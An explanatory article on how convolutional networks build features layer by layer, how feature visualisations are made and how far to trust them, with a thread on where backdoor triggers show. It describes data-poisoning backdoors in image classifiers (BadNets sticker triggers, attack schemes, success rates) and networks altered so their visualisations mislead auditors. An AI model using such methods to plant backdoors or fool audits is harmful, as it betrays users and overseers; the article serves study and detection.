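# Hierarchical feature learning in convolutional networks and the layer at which a backdoor trigger shows

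## Convolutional layers, receptive fields and backdoor triggers

A convolutional neural network, best known for image recognition, passes an image's pixels through a stack of layers to produce a prediction such as "stop sign" or "dog". On the standard account, the early layers detect edges, colours and simple textures, and the deep layers detect parts of objects and patterns specific to the classes in the training data. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, illustrated this by projecting activations back to pixels. Layer 2 of their network responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, layer 4 to things like dog faces, and layer 5 to whole objects.

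An attacker who tampers with training data can give a network a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it assign any image containing a certain trigger to a wrong class. If early layers detect only edges and colours, the trigger's effect might show best near the output. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) gave this as their intuition for analysing only the last hidden layer in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. How well this intuition holds depends partly on what a layer at a given depth can compute, some of which can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

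### Filters, feature maps and training

A network receives a greyscale image as a grid of numbers and a colour image as three such grids. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) explains this step by step.

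A 3 by 3 filter in which every row is −1, 0, 1 detects vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. On a 3 by 3 patch with such an edge, where every row is 1, 1, 9, each row contributes −1 + 0 + 9 = 8, and the total is 24. The total is 0 on a uniform patch of fives and −24 on the mirror image, where every row is 9, 1, 1. The filter therefore measures how much brighter the right side of a patch is than the left.

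The network then usually adds a constant, the bias, and applies a rectifier, the function max(0, x). With a bias of zero, the 24 stays the same and the −24 becomes 0. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of convolutions would amount to one big linear operation, so adding layers would have no benefit.

A learned filter is called a unit, or channel. Applying it at every position produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, and each number is an activation. The first layer of the Zeiler and Fergus network has 96 units, each with a 7 by 7 filter over three colour planes, or 147 weights. A filter in the second layer covers a 5 by 5 window of all 96 maps at once, so it has 2,400 weights. It can produce a high activation where a vertical edge meets a horizontal one, for example. Deeper layers can detect more complicated patterns because each layer can combine the patterns of the layer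 before it.

The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, and a stride of 2 roughly halves the width of the map. Padding adds a border of zeros around the input. For an input of width i, a filter of width k, padding p and stride s, the output has width ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1, so a 3 by 3 filter on a 4 by 4 image with no padding and a stride of 1 gives a 2 by 2 map. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a 240 by 240 image that shrinks to 200 by 200 after ten layers of 5 by 5 filters without padding, which removes 30% of the image, all of it at the edges.

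Pooling layers also slide a window over each map, but they have no weights. They replace the contents of each window with its maximum or average. This shrinks the map and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the image.

Fully connected layers follow the last convolution. Each of their units takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer before. In the Zeiler and Fergus network, the first fully connected layer receives 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers. The final layer gives one score per class, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The layer just before the final one is the last hidden layer.

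A convolutional network learns its filters through training. Training starts from arbitrary weights, runs labelled images through the network and computes a loss, which is large when the correct class receives a low probability. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Zeiler and Fergus trained on 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, in batches of 128. Their 70 passes through the data took about 12 days on one graphics card. Edge detectors appear in the first layer because they help to lower the loss. Training will also produce filters that detect any other pattern that helps, including one an attacker has planted.

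### How much of the image an activation depends on

The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input image that can influence it. Pixels outside that region cannot affect the activation, whatever the weights are. The width of the field depends only on the filter sizes and strides.

Let r be the width of the receptive field and j the distance, in input pixels, between neighbouring activations. At the image itself both equal 1. A layer with window width k and stride s changes them in this order:

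- r becomes r + (k − 1) × j
- j becomes j × s

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, solve an equivalent recursion in closed form and find that the receptive field size r equals 1 plus the sum, over all layers, of (k − 1) times the product of the strides of all earlier layers, where k is the layer's window size. The sum includes pooling layers. Rectifiers have a window of 1, so they don't change r.

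*Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) lists the window sizes and strides for a version of the Zeiler and Fergus network with five convolutional layers. With these values, the recursion runs as follows for an image 224 pixels wide.

| Layer | Window k | Stride s | Receptive field r (pixels) | Spacing j (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
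| Convolution 1 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 2 | 27 | 8 |
| Pooling 2 | 3 | 2 | 43 | 16 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 75 | 16 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 107 | 16 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 139 | 16 |

The strides account for most of the receptive field's width. A 3 by 3 filter in layer 5 adds 32 pixels to that width, whereas the same filter applied directly to the image would span only 3 pixels.

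An activation in layer 1 depends on 49 of the image's 50,176 pixels, and one in layer 2 on 729, or about 1.5%. Kaiming He and colleagues put the dominant size of objects in the ImageNet classification data at about 0.8 of the image's length. However the network is trained, a single activation in layer 1 or 2 cannot detect a whole object of that size, though a distant bird 20 pixels wide would fit inside a layer-2 field. Even a field 139 pixels wide falls somewhat short of 0.8 of the image's length, and only the fully connected layers combine evidence from the whole image.

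The arithmetic guarantees much less about deep units. A wide receptive field allows a unit to respond to an object but does not force it to. A layer-5 filter could put all its weight on the centre cell of one map and pass on the output of an edge detector far below. So half of the standard account, that early units respond only to small local patterns, follows almost entirely from the geometry of a network like this one. The other half, that deep units respond to objects and parts, is a claim about what training produces and can be settled only with evidence from trained networks.

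Later designs have even larger receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues calculate that the receptive field at the final convolutional output is 195 pixels wide for AlexNet and 212 for VGG-16, but 483 for the 50-layer ResNet and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. The last two are far wider than the images such networks usually take, so only the earlier layers of these networks limit which part of the image an activation can depend on.

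These widths are upper bounds, and the pixels inside a field do not influence the activation equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured each pixel's influence by the derivative of the activation with respect to that pixel. Many paths through the layers can connect a central pixel to the activation, while very few connect a pixel at the edge. In one dimension, with four layers of width-2 filters and all weights equal to one, the five input pixels have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths. With more layers, these binomial coefficients approach a bell curve. The effective receptive field is the central region where the pixels' influence is not negligible.

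For n layers of uniform filters of width k and stride 1, the standard deviation of the bell curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12). Twenty layers of 3 by 3 filters have a theoretical field 41 pixels wide and a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels, so most of the influence comes from a strip about 15 pixels wide. Eighty layers widen the theoretical field to 161 pixels but only double the strip, to about 29. The derivation assumes linear layers with identical weights, which no working network has, but trained networks show the same tendency. In a ResNet for labelling street scenes, Luo and colleagues found that the effective field grew from about 100 pixels across before training to about 150 after it, against a theoretical 505. These measurements use derivatives, which capture the effect of small changes, so they may understate the influence of a strong, high-contrast pattern near the edge of a field.

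Papers use "effective receptive field" in different senses, which can mislead a reader who compares their figures. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, apply it to the whole area that can influence an activation. Ren, He and colleagues (2015) do the same in *Faster R-CNN*, where they give 171 pixels, the theoretical width (139 + 2 × 16), for a 3 by 3 window on the last convolutional layer of the Zeiler and Fergus network. Below, "receptive field" without an adjective means the theoretical one.

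### Where the layered design came from

The phrase "receptive field" comes from physiology. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They found "simple" cells that fired for an edge or bar of one orientation at one place, and "complex" cells that tolerated some shift in its position. They proposed that complex cells pool the output of simple ones. Kunihiko Fukushima used this arrangement in the neocognitron, published in 1980, which alternates layers of feature-detecting cells with layers of shift-tolerant cells. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network with shared local filters to read handwritten digits. The approach became dominant in computer vision after the ImageNet competition of 2012, where, as Zeiler and Fergus recount, a convolutional network reached an error rate of 16.4%, compared with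 26.1% for the runner-up. The expectation of a hierarchy from edges to objects is thus older than the networks now used as evidence for it. The networks' designers built a hierarchy of local detectors into the architecture but left training to determine what each level detects.

### Backdoors and triggers

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the example that most later work repeats. They used a network that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added pictures of stop signs with a Post-it-sized sticker near the bottom to its training data, and labelled them as speed limits. The trained network still recognised ordinary stop signs but classified most stickered ones as speed limits.

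In this example, the sticker is the trigger, and each picture with the sticker is a poisoned sample. The source class is stop sign, and the target class is speed limit. The backdoor is the rule the network has learned. The attack success rate is the share of poisoned samples that the network assigns to the target class, measured on images it did not train on. It was 90.3% when the trigger was a yellow square, 94.2% for a picture of a bomb and 93.7% for a flower. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

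A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the network otherwise behaves normally, because the buyer will test it on clean images. With the yellow square, average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. The bomb reduced accuracy more, from 88.3% to 76.3% on genuine speed-limit signs, a drop that a careful buyer might notice.

In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) write an image with a sticker trigger as x̂ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t, where x is the clean image, t is the trigger image and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask m is 1 where the sticker goes and 0 elsewhere. Other triggers alter the whole image slightly, for instance with a faint overlay or a small warp. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that carries the trigger.

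Backdoors also differ in where they send a triggered image. With K classes and an original label y, there are three common schemes:

- **All-to-one:** every poisoned sample receives the same target label, whatever its original class. The stop-sign attack is a narrower relative, with a single source class.
- **All-to-all:** the label moves to the next class, y + 1, with the last class wrapping round to the first. A triggered 3 becomes a 4, and a triggered 4 becomes a 5.
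- **Untargeted:** the poisoned samples receive random labels, and any wrong answer counts as a success.

Gu and colleagues tried the second scheme on handwritten digits. The backdoored network put 0.56% of triggered digits in a class other than the one the attacker intended. Its error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor. They tried the third scheme on traffic signs, with the yellow square as the trigger. The backdoored network classified 1.3% of the stickered signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for a network without the backdoor.

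The schemes place different demands on the layers. In an all-to-one attack, the trigger alone can determine the output. In an all-to-all attack, the output depends on both the trigger and the true class, so the network has to preserve the evidence that a triggered 3 is a 3 until it can change the label. An untargeted backdoor has no target class for the activations to move towards. Hou and colleagues also found that, in an 18-layer ResNet, the success rate of all-to-one attacks climbed rapidly towards 100% within the first ten passes through the data, while the success rates of the other two kinds lagged behind the network's accuracy on clean images. A finding about the layer at which one kind of backdoor shows may therefore not apply to another.

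If attackers could choose the architecture, they could add a separate trigger detector to an honest network and merge the two outputs. Usually the user fixes the architecture, so the detector has to share the network's ordinary layers. Gu and colleagues looked for this detector in two networks. In the digit network, where the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, they found first-layer filters that appeared to be dedicated to it. In the traffic-sign network, where the trigger was a sticker, they found no such filters, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the sticker was present. They suggest that the network may assemble its detector over several layers because signs, and hence stickers, appear at many sizes and angles. However, they inspected pictures of filters by eye, which could easily miss a contribution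 spread thinly over many first-layer units. The digit result is harder to reconcile with a search confined to the last hidden layer, because a single bright pixel fits inside a 5 by 5 filter and the network used it from the first layer on.

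## How a hidden unit is turned into a picture, and how far to trust it

The weights of a first-layer filter apply directly to pixels, so researchers can display them as a small image and see whether it resembles an edge. The weights of a deeper filter apply to other feature maps, so displaying them the same way shows nothing recognisable. To picture what a deeper unit responds to, researchers instead collect the images that activate it most, project an activation back to pixels, or optimise an image until the unit responds strongly. Much of the evidence that deep layers detect objects consists of such pictures, so its reliability depends on these methods.

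### Collecting the images that activate a unit most

The simplest method starts with a large set of images, usually ones the network did not train on. The researcher runs each image through the network, records the highest value in the unit's feature map, and sorts the images by that value. The researcher can also crop each image to the receptive field of its highest activation. Zeiler and Fergus display the top nine patches for each unit to show roughly how much the pattern can vary in position, size and shape while still activating the unit.

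All of these images are real, and the method needs no tuning. But a patch contains many things, and the method does not show which of them activated the unit. If a unit's nine patches all show a bird on a branch, the unit might respond to the bird, the branch or the blurred leaves behind them.

The collection also depends on the image set. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, give this as a reason to prefer optimised images, since a unit may respond to something that the data barely contain. Backdoors are an extreme case, because a buyer who has only clean traffic signs will never see a stickered one among a unit's top images, even if the unit responds most strongly to the sticker. The top images will instead show whichever clean patterns activate the unit most.

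Another limitation is that the top nine photographs come from the extreme end of the unit's range, so they miss features that produce, say, 70% of the maximum activation. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) mention the same criticism of optimised pictures in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*.

### Projecting an activation back to pixels

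Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know which structure within a patch was responsible for the activation. They attached a "deconvolutional network" to each layer of the classifier. It has no learned weights of its own and runs the classifier's operations in reverse:

1. Run an image through the classifier. At every max-pooling window, record which position held the maximum. This record is called a switch.
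2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool. Put each value back at the position its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Rectify, replacing negative values with zero. The classifier's own feature maps are never negative, so a reconstruction of them should not be either.
5. Filter with the transposed weights, which means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally.
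6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below until reaching the pixels.

Suppose a pooling window held the values 3, 7, 1 and 2, with the 7 at the top right. If a value of 5 later arrives from the layer above, unpooling places it at the top right and puts zeros in the other three cells. The last filtering step adds a copy of each first-layer filter to the image, scaled by the value at that position. A value of 24 for the vertical-edge filter described earlier adds columns of −24, 0 and 24, which form a dark-to-bright edge.

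The result is a picture of the parts of the image that, according to the method, contributed to the activation. This picture can be useful. For example, the top patches for one layer-5 unit seemed to have little in common, but the projections all showed the grass in the background. A viewer with only the patches would probably have guessed that the unit responded to the objects in the foreground.

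Zeiler and Fergus checked their projections by sliding a grey square over test images and recording the total activation of a layer-5 map at each position. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the region visible in the projection. They conclude that this validates their other projections too, although they print only three examples. In one, the strongest layer-5 map responded to text on a car, while the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. So a unit can respond strongly to something that matters little to the prediction, and none of the pictures in this section show which units matter.

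Each projection is specific to one image, because the switches come from that image. Zeiler and Fergus say that a projection resembles a small piece of the original input. They followed some units through training by projecting the strongest activation at each stage, and the pictures sometimes changed abruptly because a different image now produced that activation.

### Optimising an image

Activation maximisation, which Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, needs no photographs. It holds the network's weights fixed and searches for an image x that makes the unit's activation a(x) as large as possible, usually minus a penalty R(x) for looking unnatural:

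x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)]

The search starts from random noise. It works like training, except that it adjusts the pixels instead of the weights and climbs instead of descending, which is why it is called gradient ascent:

x ← x + η ∂[a(x) − R(x)]/∂x

where η is the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi take 1,000 such steps for each picture.

The vertical-edge filter, whose rows are −1, 0, 1, shows why the penalty is necessary. While its activation is positive, the derivative with respect to the pixels is the filter. Each step therefore makes the left column darker and the right column brighter, without limit. The middle column keeps its initial noise because that noise has no effect on the activation. With the penalty R(x) = λ‖x‖², which is λ times the sum of the squared pixel values, the derivative becomes w − 2λx, where w is the filter. It reaches zero at x = w/(2λ), so the noise in the middle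 column fades and the finished picture is a scaled copy of the filter.

Deep units are harder to visualise because the derivative changes from image to image and the objective has many local maxima, so the result depends on the starting noise. The derivative also tends to contain much high-frequency detail, so ascent without a penalty produces a grainy image that activates the unit very strongly but that no person can interpret. Zhu and Cangelosi connect this to adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies after changes too small for a person to notice.

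Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published the best-known set of remedies in 2017. One is a total-variation penalty, which adds up the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, so a checkerboard with one-pixel squares gets a much higher penalty than a single clean edge.

Another remedy is jitter, which randomly shifts the image by a few pixels before each step, often with some rotation and rescaling. A one-pixel shift swaps the black and white squares of a fine checkerboard, so a step that strengthens the pattern at one position weakens it at the next. A broad edge survives because it overlaps with its shifted copy almost everywhere.

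The last remedy is to describe the image by its Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels. Each coefficient sets the strength and position of one wave that runs across the whole image. The ascent changes the coefficients z, and an inverse Fourier transform turns them into an image:

x = F⁻¹(z), z ← z + η ∂a/∂z

Switching to Fourier coordinates cannot suppress fine noise on its own, although Zhu and Cangelosi credit the switch with doing so. The Fourier transform preserves distances up to a constant factor, so plain gradient ascent follows the same path in pixel or Fourier coordinates once the step size η is adjusted. The benefit must come from treating frequencies differently, for instance by taking larger steps for low frequencies than for high ones.

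An optimised image can distinguish what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. If a unit responds to birds but not to branches, gradient ascent should not add a branch to the image. It could also bring out a pattern that is missing from every available photograph, so it may help someone looking for a trigger.

However, the penalties partly determine what the picture looks like. If a unit responds to fine noise, a method that suppresses fine noise will show something else. It might also fail to show a backdoor trigger that is a faint overlay.

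Zeiler and Fergus objected to Erhan's version because it needs careful initialisation and doesn't show how far the pattern can vary while still activating the unit. Some units also respond to several unrelated things, and a single optimised picture shows at most one of them, or a mixture. In 2016, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune proposed a partial solution that produces a separate picture for each type of image that activates the unit.

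### Feature maps of a single image

Applied papers often present feature maps as evidence of a hierarchy. *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* (Sherifi, Rustemi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to sort leaf photographs into 38 classes of healthy and diseased plants. The paper shows the first 16 feature maps from each of the network's eight convolutional layers for one test image. From these, it concludes that layers 1 and 2 detect edges and colour gradients, layers 3 and 4 detect textures and the borders of lesions, and layers 5 to 8 respond to diseased regions.

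A feature map shows where a unit responded in one image, but saying that the unit "detects lesions" is also a claim about what it would respond to in other images. A bright spot over a brown lesion is equally consistent with a unit that detects lesions, the color brown, or any sharp change in brightness. Telling these apart requires other images, such as one of a healthy leaf with a brown smudge on it.

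The display also shows maps for only 128 of the 960 units in the eight layers, about 13%, and for only 16 of the 256 units in each of the deepest layers. The maps shrink from 224 pixels across in the first layers to 28 in the last, so the deep maps would look coarser than the early ones even in an untrained network.

*CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili, 2026) prints the same kind of grid for a network that classifies retinal scans. It describes the maps more carefully, as consistent with increasingly abstract features, which is about as much as a grid of this kind can support.

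### How much of a projection comes from the input image

The grey-square test indicates that a projection marks roughly the right region, but it doesn't show how much of the detail inside that region reflects the unit and how much is copied from the photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that deconvolution is largely a partial recovery of the input.

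Their argument turns on how a signal passes down through a rectifier. Let y be the value that entered the rectifier when the image went through the network, and R the signal now arriving from above. Three methods treat R differently:

| Method | Passes R down when |
|---|---|
| Gradient, also called a saliency map | y > 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | R > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | y > 0 and R > 0 |

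Only the gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in the pixels. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that ordinary backpropagation drops parts of the signal based on values from the lower layer, while the deconvolutional network drops them based on the signal coming from the layer above.

Nie and colleagues first analysed an untrained network with one convolutional layer and random weights. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class score it starts from. The condition y > 0 keeps only the filters that responded positively to a given patch. Each of these filters has a small positive component in the direction of the patch, and their other components point in all directions. When the method adds the filters together with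 positive weights, the other components cancel and the patch remains.

This works because convolutional filters are small. For 3 by 3 filters over three colours, the theory requires at most on the order of 1,000 of them to keep the error below 0.1. A network without local filters produced a worse picture, even with 70,000 hidden units, than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

The deconvolutional network drops the condition y > 0, and in this small network it produces only noise. Adding max-pooling largely restores the condition. A pooling window passes on its largest value, which is positive if any value in the window is, so the switches mostly point to places where y > 0. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random network, its deconvolution of a photograph of a cat went from noise to a recognisable cat. In a randomly initialised VGG-16, a deeper network of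 the same general type, the deconvolution reproduced the cat in fine detail.

Training makes the recovery partial because trained filters respond to a narrower range of patches. Patches without edges, for example, drop out on the way up through the network and do not return on the way down. Nie and colleagues tested whether what remains depends on the class. They compared the pictures for two randomly chosen class scores on each of 10,000 ImageNet images, and the gradient pictures differed far more than the deconvolutions did. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the trained VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient picture a lot but hardly changed the deconvolution.

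These tests start from class scores at the top of the network, whereas Zeiler and Fergus start from a single activation in a convolutional layer. The insensitivity to class comes partly from VGG-16's first fully connected layer, whose units have such similar weight distributions that projecting back from any of them gives almost the same picture. Projections that start below this layer avoid the problem, so they can still differ between convolutional units.

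Every layer with switches and rectifiers copies some of the input patch into the projection, and projections from deeper units pass through more of these layers. A dog's face in a layer-4 projection is therefore good evidence that the patch contained a dog's face, but weaker evidence that the unit needs one to activate. A useful control would be to repeat the projection in an untrained copy of the network and see how much of the face still appears.

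### Whether the pictures help people predict activations

A picture that explains a unit should let a person predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Borowski and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. In each trial, they chose a feature map from a hidden layer and showed the participant nine reference images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. The participant then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the map more.

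The reference images were either synthetic, made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, or photographs from the ImageNet validation set. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references and in 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Without references, they were close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

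The second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of references.

| References shown | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

The bottom row repeats the conditions of the first experiment. The score for photographs barely changed, but the score for synthetic images was ten points lower, so 82% is probably somewhat high.

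Scores did not differ significantly between people with and without experience of convolutional networks, or between feature maps picked for their interpretability and maps picked at random. The second result counts against the suspicion that published pictures are only the unusually interpretable ones. Scores were reasonably high across most layers, so the pictures gave usable information about both early and deep units.

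The task was easy by design, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the map's range. A participant could succeed by matching overall appearance without being able to say what the unit detects. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants found the right image and do not know how the participants did it. The scores are best read as an upper limit on how much the pictures help.

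Photographs might have had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mainly want explanations of how a network handles natural images. This is reasonable for most purposes but less so for backdoors, where the input of interest carries an artificial pattern. The study doesn't show which type of reference would better reveal a unit that responds to a sticker. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) cites this study, which Roland Zimmermann co-led, and his later human studies as evidence that people often struggle to make sense of synthetic pictures.

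### Whether a network processes the pictures like photographs

Geirhos and colleagues raised a more basic doubt by showing that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised pictures have nothing to do with how it treats photographs. In one altered Inception-V1, units produced pictures of the Mona Lisa. Altering the pictures for the whole last layer reduced accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a 50-layer ResNet, they gave all 512 units of one layer nearly identical pictures without changing its accuracy. They conclude that a regulator, or anyone else who did not train the network, cannot rely on such pictures to audit it. The same applies to a buyer worried about a backdoor. Collections of top photographs are not safe either, since other researchers have manipulated those.

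Most networks have not been tampered with in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary Inception-V1. They made an optimised picture for each class score, ran it through the network and compared its activations in every layer with those of real photographs of the same class. If a picture of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat. They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations, and rescaled it:

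score = (s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_picture is the similarity between the picture and photographs of its class, s_same is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and s_different is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the network processes the picture like another photograph of the class, and a score of 0 means the picture is no more similar to photographs of its class than a photograph from a different class would be.

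The score was roughly 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images.

That conclusion is somewhat broader than the test supports. They chose class scores because each of those units is supposed to respond to one class, so the correct answer is known. They did not test pictures of hidden units, which matter for the edges-to-objects account. The rescaling also hides how far apart the two baselines are. In the early layers, two photographs of cats probably have little more in common than a cat and a pizza, because edges can fall anywhere, so a low score there is weak evidence against the pictures. The low scores in the middle layers are stronger evidence, because those layers supposedly respond to textures and parts, and a good picture of a cat should contain the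 parts of a cat.

The third part of *Don't trust your eyes* is a proof about predicting a unit's activation for a new image. Suppose a viewer knows which images activate the unit most and least, and the two activations, f_max and f_min. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, including trained ones, no strategy can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there is another with the same two extreme images and activations that responds very differently to other images.

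Units with the same picture can respond differently to other images. For example, two units might each take an image of two pixels, p and q, with brightness between 0 and 1. One computes 0.9p + 0.1q and the other 0.1p + 0.9q. Both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their pictures are identical. But if only p is white, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. A strong enough penalty on squared brightness would make their pictures differ, because each optimum would then be proportional to the unit's weights, as with the vertical-edge filter, but this works only because both units are linear.

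The theorem is about guarantees, so it rules out treating a picture as sufficient evidence of what a unit does. Pictures can still be informative most of the time, and Borowski's participants did predict activations well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

### Checking a picture against other evidence

Defenders of feature visualisation had already conceded part of this. In 2017 Olah and colleagues wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they later advised combining the pictures with other methods, including examples from the data. Borowski and colleagues describe Olah's approach as a kind of natural science, in which researchers study one network at length and keep their claims about it until evidence refutes them. On this view, a picture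 is a hypothesis about a unit, and the criticisms apply mainly to people who stop at the picture. There are at least three ways to go further.

One can check a unit's picture against its weights. If the picture of a layer-2 unit shows a corner, the unit should have large positive weights from a horizontal-edge unit and a vertical-edge unit, positioned so that the edges form a corner. This check does not depend on any set of images. It becomes harder with depth, because interpreting a layer-5 unit relies on having interpreted the layer-4 units correctly, which in turn depends on the layers below.

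One can also measure a unit's tuning curve, which shows how its activation changes as one property of the input varies. If the brightness of a 3 by 3 patch rises steadily by g per pixel in a direction θ degrees from horizontal, the vertical-edge filter outputs 6g cos θ. With g = 4, that is 24 at 0°, 12 at 60° and 0 at 90°. An optimised picture shows only the best case, at 0°, but the unit still responds at half strength to an edge tilted by 60°, so it is much less selective than its picture suggests. For a deep unit, the varying property might be the size or angle of a dog's head, and the test can include objects that only resemble a dog's head.

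Finally, one can ablate the unit, which means setting its activations to zero and measuring how the predictions change. This tests whether the network uses the unit, which a picture cannot show. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues suggested that units with easily understood features may be less important to a network than others. That would be a problem for the standard account, because its best-known examples are the units with the clearest pictures. Ablating a single unit can understate its role, however, since other units may do the same job.

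All three checks also apply to a unit suspected of detecting a trigger. A researcher could paste the sticker onto clean signs at several sizes and record the unit's activation each time, then ablate the unit and see whether the attack success rate falls. Both tests require a copy of the sticker, which a buyer who only suspects a backdoor does not have.

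## Simple visual primitives in the early layers

A low-level primitive is a simple local pattern, such as an edge, a line or a colour contrast, that one can describe without naming an object. A unit counts as a detector of such a pattern only if it activates when the pattern is drawn on its own and responds clearly more strongly to the pattern than to anything unrelated. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) sets out similar conditions. The pattern itself must cause the activation, rather than something that tends to appear with it. The unit must respond to many versions of the pattern, whatever their colour, brightness or texture, and must have no important second function.

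### First-layer filters

AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, has 96 first-layer filters, each 11 by 11 pixels over three colour channels. Displayed as images, most are striped patches at various angles or blobs of colour. The striped ones resemble Gabor filters, which are waves that fade out away from the centre. They respond to edges and stripes of one orientation and width, while the blobs respond to a colour or to a contrast between two colours. Alex Krizhevsky and his co-authors trained the network on two graphics cards, with half the filters on each. In every training run, the filters on one card came out mostly grey and those on the other mostly coloured.

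This is the firmest evidence for the standard account, because first-layer filters can be viewed without a visualisation method. But Zeiler and Fergus found that AlexNet's first-layer filters covered very high and very low frequencies and little in between. They also found artefacts in the second layer, which they traced to the first layer's stride of 4. A map sampled every 4 pixels can represent only waves at least 8 pixels long, and shorter ones show up as false coarse patterns. Reducing the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2 removed the artefacts and improved accuracy. They also had to cap the filters' magnitude during training to stop a few of them from dominating the layer. Training tends to produce edge and colour filters, but how well they cover the possible edges depends on the designer's choices.

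### The first five layers of InceptionV1

In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues (2020) sorted the 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers into families. They used images optimised to activate each unit, photographs that strongly activate it, and its weights to and from the adjacent layers. The receptive fields in the table follow from the recursion given earlier. The mixed layers contain parallel branches, so the table gives the receptive field of the widest branch for those layers.

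| Layer | Units | Receptive field (pixels) | Main families |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7 | Gabor filters and colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 11 | Edges regardless of which side is dark, colour contrasts, low-frequency patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 19 | Lines (about 25%), colour contrasts, textures, corners, tiny curves |
| mixed3a | 256 | 59 | Curves, small circles, triangles, textures, absence of colour, changes of frequency (15 units, 6%) |
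| mixed3b | 480 | 91 | Object boundaries, curves (10 units, 2%), spirals, fur, eyes, crude small heads |

Dynamically Typed's *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, a newsletter summary of the inventory, reports that the two conv2d0 families together make up 85% of the layer. Every later layer is less uniform, and the number of families grows to more than a dozen in mixed3b.

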